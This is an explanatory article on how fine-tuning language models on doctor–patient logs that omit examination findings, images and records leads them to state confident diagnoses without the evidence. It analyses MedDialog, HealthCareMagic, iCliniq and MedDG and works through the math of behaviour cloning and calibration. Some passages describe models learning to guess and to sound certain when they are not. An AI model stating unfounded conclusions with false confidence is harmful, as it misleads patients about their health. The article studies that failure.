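# Training language models on expert conversations that omit what the expert knew

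## Imitating experts, and what calibration means

Developers who want a language model to give professional advice often train it on consultation logs, which are records of what professionals such as doctors, lawyers and engineers said to the people they advised. These logs contain the words of the conversation but may omit other information the professional had.

In a hypothetical case, a patient describes a cough that has lasted nine days, with a fever since the weekend. The doctor listens to the patient's chest, hears crackling low on the right side, and says, "This is pneumonia." The log contains only the complaint and the diagnosis, because neither of them spoke during the examination.

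A model that learns from this log gets the cough and the fever as its input and "This is pneumonia" as the correct reply. The log omits the crackling that the doctor heard. That sound would not have been conclusive. *The diagnostic accuracy of lung auscultation in adult patients*, a meta-analysis, reports low accuracy across eleven studies that checked listening against chest X-rays for pneumonia. Still, it was evidence, and a clinician who had only the text should reply differently. In *Suspected acute respiratory infection in over 16s* (2023), NICE, which writes clinical guidance for England, explicitly tells clinicians who suspect pneumonia at first contact by phone, video or message to arrange a face-to-face assessment. The doctor skipped that step because the patient was already in the room.

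Researchers put real consultations into the same two-part format. *BRIDGE* (2025), a set of tests on clinical text, includes a task built from HealthCareMagic-100k, a collection of exchanges from an online consultation service. The model receives the patient's question and is instructed to write the doctor's reply without any explanation. Doctors on an online service can't listen to a patient's chest either, so this collection illustrates the format but not the case where the doctor has stethoscope findings that the model lacks.

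### Learning from an expert's words

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. To produce a reply, the software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The model gets its general ability from pretraining, in which it is trained to predict the next token in a huge amount of ordinary text.

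Fine-tuning is further training on a chosen set of examples, each a prompt paired with a reply that the developer wants; *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) defines it similarly. It makes each token the expert wrote more probable. After a few thousand examples, the model's output starts to resemble them in format and phrasing. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of training models, the model copies the expert's path but does not learn why the path was good. The search agent in that account still needed a round of fine-tuning before reinforcement learning (training by trial and graded reward) could start, because until then it produced nothing well-formed enough to grade.

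The mathematics is short. Write $x$ for the visible text and $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ for the expert's reply, token by token. The probability $P$ that the model gives to the whole reply is the product of its probabilities for the single tokens, and the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is the negative logarithm of that product. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) sets the loss out token by token, which amounts to:

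$$\text{loss} = -\big[\log P(y_1 \mid x) + \log P(y_2 \mid x, y_1) + \dots + \log P(y_T \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{T-1})\big]$$

Suppose the model gives the three words "This", "is" and "pneumonia" probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1. The reply then has a probability of 0.04 and a loss of about 3.2. If training raises the probability of "pneumonia" to 0.6 and leaves the others unchanged, the reply's probability rises to 0.24 and the loss falls to about 1.4. The loss fell only because the diagnosis became more likely after a complaint of cough and fever, and no term in the formula measures whether those symptoms justified it.

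Researchers who train robots and game-playing programs call this method behaviour cloning. It trains a model to reproduce an expert's recorded actions by making those actions as probable as possible. For a language model, the action is the reply. Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026) define behaviour cloning in *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?* as choosing the model with the lowest average loss over the expert's demonstrations. They point out that when the loss is the negative log-probability, this is the objective of supervised fine-tuning. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) calls behaviour cloning and supervised fine-tuning only "closely related".

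In the standard definition, the expert answers the same $x$ that the model receives, so the reply comes from a distribution $\pi^{e}(y \mid x)$. But the doctor also had other information, $h$, so the reply came from $\pi^{e}(y \mid x, h)$. The training loss still conditions the model on $x$ alone.

Imitation can work very well when the expert and learner have the same input. Zhang and colleagues trained expert models with reinforcement learning, then fine-tuned the original models on the experts' solutions to number puzzles and mathematics problems. The fine-tuned models matched the experts. Imitation itself is therefore not the problem, at least when the learner is capable of doing what the expert does.

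### Hidden context and two other gaps

The $h$ in the doctor's reply is hidden context, meaning information about the case that the expert had and the model's input lacks. It might be a sound in the chest, an X-ray on a second screen, or a note from last year's visit. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, 2022) studied learners that can't observe something the expert can, but can sometimes infer it as events unfold. A doctor may likewise reveal the hidden context late in a consultation, by mentioning the crackling in the chest when explaining the prescription, but this doesn't help a model that has already had to name a diagnosis.

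*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) uses "privileged information" only for missing facts that the expert could observe. It treats influences the expert cannot observe as noise that contaminates the demonstrations. For example, a faulty stethoscope that crackled on every chest would also distort the log, but the fault would be hidden from the doctor as well as the model.

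Bad answers also come from gaps in the model's medical knowledge. If the doctor's reply names a drug and a dose that the model never properly learned in pretraining, fine-tuning pushes the model to state a fact it cannot recall. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) isolated this effect in *Stick to What You Know*. They questioned a small model, Qwen 3 4B, in several ways to find which factual claims in a set of training replies it could already recall. Then they fine-tuned copies of it on the same prompts, with the same number of refusals among the replies, but varied the share of claims the original model could recall.

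| Recallable share of factual claims in training | Supported claims in the biographies written | Refusals, out of 500 requests |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51.8% | 214 |
| 50% | 39.5% | 13 |
| 0% | 39.1% | 4 |

Making half the training facts unfamiliar caused nearly all the damage and nearly eliminated refusals. The more careful model also made fewer supported claims, 2,679 in total compared with 4,268 for the model trained on an even mix. The experiment covers only one model and one dataset. The training replies with fewer claims the model could recall also had fewer claims overall, which the researchers could not control for.

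Researchers disagree about why this happens. Becker and colleagues think fine-tuning teaches a model when to answer and how confidently, so training it on unfamiliar answers rewards guessing. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) attributes the problem mainly to interference with facts the model has already stored. In its experiments, a model that had learned that "Bergadena", an invented city, is in Greece began to make mistakes about real cities such as Milan. This didn't happen when a meaningless label replaced the city-like name. The dispute hardly matters for the patient with the cough, because a model that retained every textbook fact would still have no information about how that patient's chest sounded.

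A model may also be unable to carry out an expert's reasoning even when the input contains all the information it needs. Experts writing for other people leave out steps. *Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation* (Mendes, Park and Ritter, 2026) gives the example of a geometry solution that relies on an angle being acute without proving it. A human reader fills in the missing step, but a model fine-tuned on such solutions learns to skip steps, and its own reasoning gets worse. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that a small model trained on a far stronger model's solutions to school mathematics problems performed much worse than that model.

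One way to distinguish a lack of knowledge or reasoning from hidden context is to imagine giving the same text to an excellent physician with a medical library and plenty of time. If the physician could defend the diagnosis, the model lacks knowledge or reasoning ability, and a better model might fix the failure. If the physician would need to examine the patient, the context is hidden. A bigger model may then pick up faint clues in the wording, but it cannot recover a fact that the text gives no evidence of.

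Models also fill in missing context without any training on consultation logs. In *LLMs as Implicit Imputers*, van Buuren (2026) asked OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini reading-comprehension questions ten times each, with and without the paragraph that contained the answer. The model could name the team that represented the AFC at Super Bowl 50 from memory, so it answered correctly either way. Without the paragraph, it invented various themes for the event, such as "Legacy Game" and "Celebration of Champions", and consistently gave an answer about Asian football when asked what AFC stands for. It gave a consistent wrong answer of this kind to 41 of the 400 questions. The setup allowed replies of only one to three words, which left little room to object that something was missing.

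Models also guess because the usual training and tests reward a guess over an admission of uncertainty (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*). So if a medical model jumps to conclusions, that alone doesn't show that the cause is evidence the doctors left unstated. To establish that cause, researchers would need to compare the model with one trained the same way on logs where the evidence is written down.

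### Calibration

A set of answers is calibrated if a fraction $p$ of the answers given with confidence $p$ are correct (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026, *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*).

A set of 100 diagnoses, 70 of them right, has an accuracy of 70% whatever confidence each diagnosis came with. If each came with a confidence of 70%, the set is perfectly calibrated, but the confidences don't help identify the 30 wrong diagnoses. The set is also calibrated if 60 diagnoses came with a confidence of 90% and 54 of those were right, while the other 40 came with a confidence of 40% and 16 of those were right. These confidences are far more useful because they show which diagnoses need checking. If all 100 came with a confidence of 95%, the set is overconfident by 25 percentage points.

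A model that has only the patient's complaint can be as well calibrated as the doctor who examined the patient, but it has to be less confident. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense distinguish uncertainty caused by an under-specified input from uncertainty caused by missing knowledge. They recommend abstaining in the first case and retrieval or more training in the second. In a consultation, there is often a better option than abstaining, because one question or examination may supply the missing fact.

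The word "confidence" can mean two things in a language model. Token probability is the number the model assigns to the next token. Stated confidence is the certainty expressed in the answer, whether through a figure ("I am 90% sure"), a hedge ("possibly") or a flat assertion. Users normally see only the text. If a model gives "pneumonia" a probability of 0.3 and the software selects it at random, the patient reads "This is pneumonia", just as they would if the probability had been 0.99.

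When asked how sure it is, the model also answers by imitating the experts. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that such a model has learned how people express confidence but not how often those people are right. A doctor who has just examined a patient has good reason to sound sure, and the model copies that tone along with the diagnosis, without access to what the doctor found.

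A model's token probabilities may be better calibrated than the confidence its sentences express. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. If a model puts 70% of its probability on answers that are right only 60% of the time, moving some of that probability elsewhere would lower its loss, so training that minimises the loss tends to remove the mismatch. They tested the idea on mathematics and trivia questions by drawing 50 answers to each and measuring how often the most common answer came up. In one family of models, the pretrained version and the version that was only fine-tuned were better calibrated than a third version, which was also trained on preferences between answers. Consultations are very different from trivia, but the result raises the possibility that a model cloned from consultation logs could be well calibrated across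 50 drawn replies while each patient receives only one of them, worded as though someone had listened to the patient's chest.

Claims about overconfidence need to include the measure of confidence used. Studies disagree about whether token probability or stated confidence is better calibrated, and *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) finds that the ranking can change with the method of comparison even when the answers are identical.

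### Three links to test

A model trained on expert conversations learns to state expert conclusions on too little information only if three conditions hold.

The logs must omit context that the conclusions depended on. Some doctors talk through an examination as they do it, and a transcript of such a visit omits much less.

Imitating experts without the facts they knew must then lead the model to draw unfounded conclusions, beyond the guessing that models do for other reasons. This might not happen if the rest of the conversation usually reveals the missing fact, or if the logs contain enough replies like "come in and let me listen" for the model to learn those instead.

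The conclusions must also sound more certain than the evidence justifies. A model that replied "possibly pneumonia, but someone needs to listen to your chest" would have the same limited evidence, but its stated confidence could still be right.

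## What doctors know that their transcripts leave out

Doctors often mention evidence that is missing from the transcript, so anyone with a set of consultation logs can look for these gaps. For example, a reply might refer to a photo, or to a scan from another hospital, that the text doesn't include. Most large public collections come from websites where doctors answer written questions. Patients on these sites also upload pictures and lab reports, but the people who turned the conversations into training data usually kept only the text.

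### Five kinds of hidden context

In a physical examination, doctors use their hands, ears and instruments to detect signs such as crackling in the chest or an abdomen that stays rigid when pressed, which can mean the patient may need surgery. *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (Nagda, Lee and colleagues, 2026) lists examinations that are impossible over an ordinary video call, including listening with a stethoscope, tapping the chest, pressing deep into the abdomen and looking inside the eye. A transcript of a clinic visit also omits the results of these examinations unless the doctor says them aloud.

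In online consultations, the missing item is more often an image. In *MedDialog*, He, Chen and colleagues print a consultation from the Chinese website haodf.com in which a parent writes that the corners of a baby's eyes are red and sometimes raw. The doctor diagnoses blepharitis, an inflammation of the eyelid's edge, and adds that the picture isn't very clear, but the printed record doesn't include the picture. Later the doctor says it could be blepharitis or a stye, and the closing summary in Chinese records a stye. Readers can't tell from the text what the photo contributed to either diagnosis.

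Transcripts also leave out test results and medical records. The *Dataset Card for MedDialog*, the dataset's documentation page, includes a consultation about a toddler with a lump in the groin that swells when the child cries and disappears when the child calms down. A private clinic had called it a hernia, and the parent asks about surgery. The parent's message doesn't mention an ultrasound, but the doctor answers that the ultrasound from another hospital is unclear, that the lump may be a hydrocele (a collection of fluid around the testicle), and that the family can come in for a new scan.

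A doctor's memory of earlier visits is harder to spot in a transcript, because the doctor has no reason to mention it. Suppose a doctor looks at a mole in March and again in September, then says, "That's nothing to worry about." The doctor says this because the mole hasn't changed in six months, but the September transcript contains only a question about a mole and a reassuring answer.

Doctors also make assumptions about the patients they usually see. A doctor in a region with a lot of malaria may suspect it in anyone with a fever, and would be wrong to do the same in Norway. One reply in the documentation for MedDialog makes such an assumption explicit. A patient with a sore throat asks for something to boost the immune system, and the doctor's reply begins with "during this pandemic" and ends with a date in March 2020. Without those details, a model would have to guess which illnesses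 were spreading at the time.

Local assumptions, unlike the other kinds of missing context, can hold for nearly everyone in the training data and then fail when a developer offers the model in another country. The sound of a chest varies from one patient to the next, so a model that guesses it will be wrong about some patients in any country. He et al. count it as an advantage that the patients in their English data come from all over the world. But each English record consists of a description and a conversation, so it shows where a patient lives only if someone mentions it.

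### MedDialog

The English part of MedDialog contains 257,454 consultations from 2008 to 2020, collected from two websites, iCliniq and HealthCareMagic. Each consultation consists of one question from a patient and one reply from a doctor.

The replies do contain questions. In the example He and colleagues print, a 39-year-old woman reports mild chest pain, a low blood count and low vitamin B12. The doctor asks whether she has heartburn, but recommends a muscle relaxant, vitamin tablets and iron-rich food in the same message. The record doesn't include her answer, if she gave one. A model trained on these pairs can learn to ask questions, but it gets no examples of a doctor reading the answer and changing the advice.

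The doctor also advises her to lose weight, although she never says what she weighs. She may have entered her weight on a form that isn't in the dataset, or the doctor may give that advice to most people with chest pain. These explanations have different implications for the hidden-context theory, but the log doesn't show which is correct.

The Chinese part is larger, with 1,145,231 consultations from haodf.com, and its conversations go back and forth a little more. Doctors speak about 1.7 times per consultation, counting consecutive messages from the same person as one. Patients also fill in a form covering how long they have been ill, their medications, allergies and past diseases, so the text includes some of the medical history for a model to use.

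He and colleagues describe no filtering of either part, so replies that depend on a picture or a report stayed in. Later packaging may have made the problem worse. According to the documentation page, the original Chinese consultations include the patient's description of the condition, but the prepared version keeps only the dialogue and some identifying details, such as the web address. The parent of the toddler with the lump may well have mentioned the ultrasound in that description. If so, the doctor's reply made sense on the website, but the prepared version leaves out the information it was based on.

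### HealthCareMagic-100k and iCliniq

Li, Li and colleagues (2023) built ChatDoctor, a medical chat model, by fine-tuning Meta's general language model LLaMA on about 100,000 conversations from HealthCareMagic. They filtered the conversations by hand and by software, removed the identities of doctors and patients, and corrected the grammar with language tools. They don't mention attachments or any check on whether a reply followed from what the patient had written.

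The grammar correction seems to have changed some of the medical content. In one circulating copy of the data, a doctor advises a patient with a stubborn cough to try "Darling with Luke warm salt water", where "Darling" was presumably "gargling". Another doctor tells the parent of a child who can't yet walk that the brain scan suggests "Periventricular Leukoplakia". Leukoplakia is a white patch in the mouth, and the doctor almost certainly meant leukomalacia, an injury to the brain's white matter. This kind of cleaning can change a doctor's conclusion, but it can't restore the evidence behind it. Many replies in that copy have been reduced to a greeting and a full stop, so a model would learn very little from them, including unfounded diagnoses.

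Li and colleagues also collected about 10,000 conversations from iCliniq, which they used to test the model. Consultations from this website provide some of the clearest evidence of missing material, because many contain the bracketed note "attachment removed to protect patient identity". The note appears, for instance, in a reply to a 26-year-old man who passes blood after eating spicy food. The doctor has gone through his test reports and introduces a couple of points "in view of that", but the transcript includes neither the reports nor the points.

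Another patient asks about dark patches around the armpits and groin. The doctor says that the pictures are hazy but that the patches look like pityriasis versicolor, a fungal skin infection, and asks for clearer photos of the chest, back and shoulders. The transcript doesn't include the pictures. The reply also has no note about a removed attachment, so a developer who deleted every reply containing that note would miss this one. A model that imitated the whole reply would name the infection too early, but it would also ask for better photos.

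Such replies can distort testing as well as training. Li and colleagues scored ChatDoctor by how closely its answers matched the iCliniq doctors' in meaning, and it beat ChatGPT on all three of their measures. When a doctor's answer was based on a photo, this method rewards a model for guessing what the photo showed and penalizes it for correctly replying, "I can't tell without seeing it."

### MedDG

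Liu, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *MedDG*, removed some of the conversations in which the doctor had information that the transcript leaves out. They gathered more than 100,000 dialogues from the stomach and bowel department of Doctor Chunyu, a Chinese consultation website. They discarded any dialogue that contained images or sound, and any with fewer than 10 or more than 50 messages, which left 17,864 dialogues.

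They chose this department because its questions are common and varied, and because early advice about stomach and bowel trouble depends less on examinations than early advice about other diseases does. By looking for conversations that suited online consultation, they avoided some of the specialties where a doctor most needs to see or touch the patient.

Liu and colleagues don't say how many dialogues each rule removed, so we can't tell how many consultations depended on images. The length rule may have removed most of the four in five that were discarded, and some dialogues with images may have made sense without them. MedDG shows that a developer can discard every conversation with a picture or a recording and still have thousands of long ones left, at least in a specialty that suits text.

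Some references to unseen evidence remain after images are removed. About 8% of the medical terms that Liu and colleagues labelled in the dialogues are examinations, or roughly one mention per conversation. The most common is gastroscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera into the stomach. The count doesn't distinguish between a doctor ordering a gastroscopy and a doctor relying on the result. If the patient has typed out the result, the model has at least a summary of the evidence.

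None of the papers behind these datasets counts the replies that depend on missing material. Searching for words such as "photo" or "report" would give a poor estimate, because it would include doctors who ask for a photo and miss doctors who looked at one without saying so. A good count would need clinicians to read a random sample and mark each conclusion they couldn't justify from the text alone.

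### Many online doctors had only the text

Such a count might be low. A doctor who answers a written question with no attachments has the same information as the model, so the reply doesn't depend on facts about the case that the model lacks. Li and colleagues include an example from iCliniq in which a patient with a one-sided headache, a heavy cold and a cough fears a brain tumour. The doctor twice begins a judgement with "Based on what you have told", says sinusitis is more likely, and suggests scans of the brain and sinuses, all of which a physician could justify from the message alone.

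Some doctors also say what information they lack, so the logs contain examples of caution as well as unexplained diagnoses. The doctor who replied about the child's brain scan acknowledges not having the images and reasons from the written report that the parent copied out. On haodf.com, a patient with ankylosing spondylitis, an inflammatory disease of the spine, describes pain at night. The doctor replies that it should be no problem but that it would be best to upload the images. An iCliniq doctor tells a man with spots near his penis that it is very difficult to say what they are, and asks for photos.

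But a doctor can conclude too much even when the transcript leaves nothing out. One patient on HealthCareMagic has had several brief interruptions of the blood supply to the brain, and on two recent days had trouble getting words out. The doctor answers, "This is probably Multi Infarct Dementia", a lasting decline caused by repeated strokes, and only then says that the patient needs an examination and scans. As far as the record shows, the doctor had only the message to go on. A model that copied this reply would be copying the doctor's jump to a conclusion, and filling in hidden context wouldn't fix that.

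### How much doctors lose when they can only type

If doctors reach nearly the same diagnoses by text as when they can see the patient, the sights and sounds missing from a transcript may rarely decide the diagnosis. Nagda and colleagues collected some evidence on this while testing AMIE, an experimental medical system from Google that can consult by text, voice or video.

The pilot used 20 scripted cases played by professional actors. Each actor went through the case six times, once with AMIE and once with a human doctor in each of text, audio and video. A different doctor took each of the three human sessions, so no doctor saw the same case twice. Another AI model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, scored every consultation against a 20-point checklist written for the case. The table gives the average percentage of points earned, with 95% intervals in brackets.

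| | Text | Audio | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation and examination, AMIE | 42.5 (27.5–57.5) | 52.1 (38.3–65.4) | 70.4 (59.2–81.7) |
| Observation and examination, doctors | 26.2 (13.8–38.8) | 37.9 (25.0–52.1) | 55.0 (38.8–71.2) |
| Reasoning and diagnosis, AMIE | 92.5 (86.2–97.5) | 90.0 (81.2–97.5) | 97.5 (93.8–100) |
| Reasoning and diagnosis, doctors | 75.0 (61.2–87.5) | 80.0 (68.8–90.0) | 76.2 (61.3–90.0) |

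Switching from text to video raised the examination score by 28 or 29 points for both AMIE and the doctors. The diagnosis score rose by 5 points for AMIE and by about 1 for the doctors, well within the noise. With only 20 cases, the intervals are so wide that a real ten-point drop in the doctors' diagnosis score could easily have gone undetected.

The scoring model received the transcript and a questionnaire that the doctor or AMIE filled in afterwards, but not the video. A doctor who noticed the patient wince but never mentioned it got no credit for noticing, so the pilot may understate how much the doctors saw.

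Text also made the doctors worse at asking questions. They scored 57.5% on taking the patient's history by text and 77.5% by audio, while AMIE scored 78.3% in both. Nagda and colleagues point out that doctors have more practice with phone and video consultations than with typing. A log of typed consultations may therefore lack some facts because the doctor never learned them, which is a different problem from the doctor knowing them and not writing them down.

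The main study was larger, with 100 new cases and experienced doctors as judges. It compared AMIE by text with AMIE by video but had no human doctors working by text. Video raised AMIE's overall score from 75% to 83%, mostly because of better observation and examination. Its diagnoses were about as accurate by text as by video. Nagda and colleagues suggest that a good question can often make up for a missed visual cue. They also cite older clinical research in which the patient's history alone was enough to make the right diagnosis in the vast majority of outpatient visits.

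This is the best evidence that hidden context might matter less than the examples suggest, but the choice of cases favoured text. The researchers left out skin disease and other conditions with signs that actors can't simulate, such as a rash or a crackling lung. They also left out routine follow-up visits for long-term illness, where a doctor's memory of the patient would count most. Doctors couldn't use a stethoscope even in the video sessions, so they could not have heard the pneumonia patient's crackling chest in any of the six versions of the pilot.

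The text sessions also allowed follow-up questions, unlike the English part of MedDialog. In one script, a woman with stomach pain has taken ibuprofen almost every day for two weeks, and the actor reveals this only if asked. The answer matters because ibuprofen can irritate the stomach. AMIE or a doctor could get it by typing one more line, but a model trained on single replies learns only from doctors who had to answer straight away.

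A doctor consulting by text knows they can't see the patient, so they can ask the patient to describe how they walk. On video, the doctor can see a limp and name the problem without anyone describing the limp, so the transcript omits it. The pilot measured how well doctors work when they know they can't see the patient. To measure what transcripts leave out, researchers would have to give transcripts of the video consultations to other clinicians and ask whether they could defend the same diagnosis.

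## What a model learns when the deciding fact is missing

A model trained on transcripts that omit the deciding fact still has to assign a probability to every possible reply, and a short calculation shows which probabilities training pushes it towards.

Suppose a log holds 1,000 visits from patients with a cough and fever, like the one described earlier, and they all describe exactly the same symptoms. The doctors hear crackles in 300 chests and nothing unusual in the other 700. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that crackles always mean pneumonia and that the doctors never make mistakes or hedge. They tell the 300 "This is pneumonia" and the 700 "This is a cold". The log contains the symptoms and the replies but not what the doctors heard.

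### Averaging over the hidden fact

Let $q$ be the probability that the model gives to the pneumonia reply, with the remaining $1-q$ going to the cold. Its average loss per visit is

$$-0.3\log q - 0.7\log(1-q)$$

A low $q$ raises the loss on the 300 pneumonia replies, and a high $q$ raises it on the 700 cold replies. The loss is lowest where $0.3/q = 0.7/(1-q)$, which gives $q = 0.3$. The best imitator therefore gives pneumonia a probability equal to its share of the log. It gives no probability to any other reply, because that would leave less for the two that occur.

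The AI researcher Leo Gao drew out the consequences in *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated* (2021). With $x$ for the visible text, $h$ for the hidden fact and $y$ for the reply, the best imitator's probabilities are

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_h P(h \mid x)\,P(y \mid x, h)$$

The sum runs over every value the hidden fact could take. For the pneumonia reply, it is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0, or 0.3. Gao's version leaves out the visible text and uses $x$ for the expert's output, so it is $P(x) = \sum_h P(x \mid h)P(h)$.

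The same formula also describes drawing a value of $h$ at random, according to how common it is among patients with this text, and then replying as the expert would after observing that value. Both methods produce the same replies with the same frequencies, so nobody could tell them apart from the output. The model needn't simulate an examination internally, but its replies will look as if someone had made up a finding for each patient and then treated it as real.

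Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, had already proved the averaging result for agents that move around simulated worlds. Their learner averages the teacher's behaviour over all situations that look the same to the learner. It can therefore behave differently from the teacher, a difference they call the imitation gap, and perform much worse.

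### What happens to the 1,000 patients

If 1,000 new patients with the same symptoms write to the model, and the software draws each reply at random from the model's probabilities, the expected results are:

| | Model replies "pneumonia" | Model replies "a cold" |
|---|---|---|
| 300 patients with crackles | 90 | 210 |
| 700 patients with clear chests | 210 | 490 |

The model is right about 580 patients, or 58% (0.3² + 0.7²). It misses pneumonia in 210, which is 21% of all patients and 70% of those who have it. It tells another 210 patients that they have pneumonia when they have a cold.

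Developers can also set the software to pick the most likely reply every time. It then tells all 1,000 patients "This is a cold", which is right for 70% of them. No rule for choosing between these two replies from this text can be right more often. But this setting misses every case of pneumonia, so it is more dangerous here than the other setting, even though it is more accurate. Neither setting ever sends a patient to be examined.

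### The general result

Hossain, Kousar and Tourni (2026) prove the same result more generally in *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning*. They study a method in which a model attempts a mathematics problem and then learns from a copy of itself that also has the solution. The copy is an informed teacher, meaning a model with extra information whose outputs train a student that lacks it. At each token of the attempt, training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

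Write $z$ for everything the student can see, $R$ for the hidden context and $A$ for the next token. The teacher's probabilities are $q(a \mid z, R)$ and the student's are $p(a \mid z)$. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_a q(a)\log\frac{q(a)}{p(a)}$$

The loss is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and positive otherwise. Training minimises its average over the values of $R$ that could accompany $z$. According to their Proposition 1, the best student is the average of the teacher over those values. Even this student has an average loss equal to the conditional mutual information, $I(A;R \mid Z=z)$. Its probabilities are at least as spread out as the teacher's are on average.

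All of this follows from one rearrangement. Let $\bar q$ be the average teacher, and let $H$ stand for entropy, the usual measure of spread, which is $H(p) = -\sum_a p(a)\log p(a)$. Expanding the logarithm in the loss gives

$$\mathbb{E}_R\,\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \big[H(\bar q) - \mathbb{E}_R H(q)\big] + \mathrm{KL}(\bar q \,\|\, p)$$

where $\mathbb{E}_R$ means the average over $R$. Training can change only the last term, because the student's probabilities $p$ appear nowhere else. That term falls to zero when $p = \bar q$, so the best student is the average teacher.

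The bracketed term is the remaining loss. It is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much learning $R$ reduces uncertainty about the next token on average. It can't be negative, because averaging probability distributions never gives a result less spread out than they were on average. So $H(\bar q)$ is at least $\mathbb{E}_R H(q)$, which is the claim about spread.

In the cough example, a doctor who has heard the chest always gives the same reply to the same finding, so the teacher's entropy is zero. The average of the two cases has an entropy of $-0.3\log_2 0.3 - 0.7\log_2 0.7$, so the unavoidable loss is about 0.88 bits per patient, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. A bigger model can't reduce this loss for new patients who all send the same text, which fits Gao's expectation that the problem would persist even in models with superhuman abilities.

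Fine-tuning on a log differs slightly from learning from a teacher model, because the log contains one reply per visit rather than the doctor's probabilities for all possible replies. Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence controls entropy in distillation*, treat the people who wrote the data as an implicit teacher that the model can only sample from. The best student is the same in both cases, but with a log its loss also includes the teacher's own entropy, which comes in part from the different ways a doctor might word the same diagnosis.

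The unavoidable loss doesn't measure harm. Nguyen, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove the same decomposition in *Privileged Likelihood is not Automatically Value* and give an example where the hidden context affects only style. If half the doctors open with "This is" and half with "You've got", and the log doesn't identify the doctor, the missing fact adds one bit of loss but harms no one. The missing stethoscope finding adds less loss than that but leaves 210 cases of pneumonia undetected.

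The averaging result also depends on the direction of the divergence. If training minimises $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$ instead, Nguyen and colleagues show that the best student is a normalised geometric mean of the teacher's probabilities. Suppose the doctor gives the right reply with a probability of 99% and the wrong one with 1%. The ordinary average still gives pneumonia a probability of about 30%, but the geometric mean gives it about 14%. Standard fine-tuning on a log corresponds to the ordinary average.

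### Correct probabilities, overconfident sentences

The model's token probabilities in the cough example are perfectly calibrated. Replies that it gives a probability of 30% are right 30% of the time, and replies that it gives 70% are right 70% of the time. The replies it sends have an average probability of 58%, and 58% of them are right.

Every sentence the model sends is still overconfident. "This is pneumonia" and "This is a cold" sound certain, so a patient who takes them that way will expect the model to always be right, but it is right 58% of the time.

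Gao's claim that behaviour cloning gives a model no incentive to be calibrated is correct about stated confidence, because the loss rewards the model for reproducing the doctors' wording whatever its own probabilities are. The claim is too strong for token probabilities, since the loss pushed $q$ to exactly the right value.

Suppose the model shifted half its probability to the hedge "It could be pneumonia, so someone needs to listen to your chest". No doctor in the log says this, so the probabilities of the two replies that do occur would halve and the loss would rise by one bit per patient. By this measure, the hedge is a worse imitation of the doctors than a wrong diagnosis is, even though it is the most honest reply.

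Zucchet and Linderman prove that when training reaches an optimum, a model's average entropy and average loss on its training data are equal, as in the cough example, where both are 0.88 bits. A student that can't match its teacher therefore ends up, in their words, "more uncertain rather than overconfident". They tested this on OLMo 2, a family of open models in several sizes, and the two averages were close on the data each model was last trained on. This supports the claim that fine-tuned models keep roughly the right amount of uncertainty in their token probabilities. But both are averages over a whole dataset, so overconfidence on some prompts could cancel out underconfidence on others.

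"More uncertain" also means more uncertain than the teacher, not than the model was before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning lowered the entropy of the OLMo 2 models because the fine-tuning data varied less than ordinary text. A pretrained model might continue the cough message in dozens of ways, including hedges and questions, but after fine-tuning on the 1,000 visits it would give only one of two unhedged diagnoses. Similarly, *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) reports that students express less uncertainty when their teachers have more information.

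The model's remaining uncertainty shows up only as disagreement between its replies. Given the same message 50 times, it would diagnose pneumonia about 15 times and a cold about 35 times, but a patient sends the message once and sees only one diagnosis.

### Questions the expert didn't need to ask

People ask about what they don't know, so an expert who knows more than the model asks fewer questions than the model should. Gao argues that a model trained to imitate the expert will ask only as often as the expert did, then guess the facts it still lacks.

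Suppose 100 of the 1,000 visits were by phone, and the doctor said "Come in and let me listen to your chest" in all of those. If the log doesn't show which visits were by phone, the best imitator says this to 10% of patients, picked at random. It should say it to all of them, because it hasn't listened to anyone's chest. If the log does show this, and the developer marks every live conversation as a phone call, the model can learn to ask every time.

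Weihs and colleagues give an example in which the safe choice never appears in the demonstrations. An agent faces several doors. The first opens only with a fixed code and always gives a reward of 1. Behind one of the others is a reward of 2, and behind each of the rest is a penalty of 2. The position of the good door changes each time. An expert who knows where it is walks straight to it and never enters the code. The imitator can't see which door is good, so it picks at random among the doors that the expert uses. With four doors, it loses two thirds of a point on average, while entering the code would earn one point every time.

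*Against mimicry*, an essay on Arbital from Paul Christiano's AI control blog, makes a similar point about ability. A person stacks blocks in about three seconds 95% of the time and otherwise knocks them over. A robot needs ten seconds to stack them but can knock them over just as a person does. By many natural measures of similarity, the robot imitates the person best by knocking the blocks over every time. The useful behaviour is to stack them slowly, which the person never does. For a medical model, the useful behaviour may be asking for an examination that the doctor in the log has already done.

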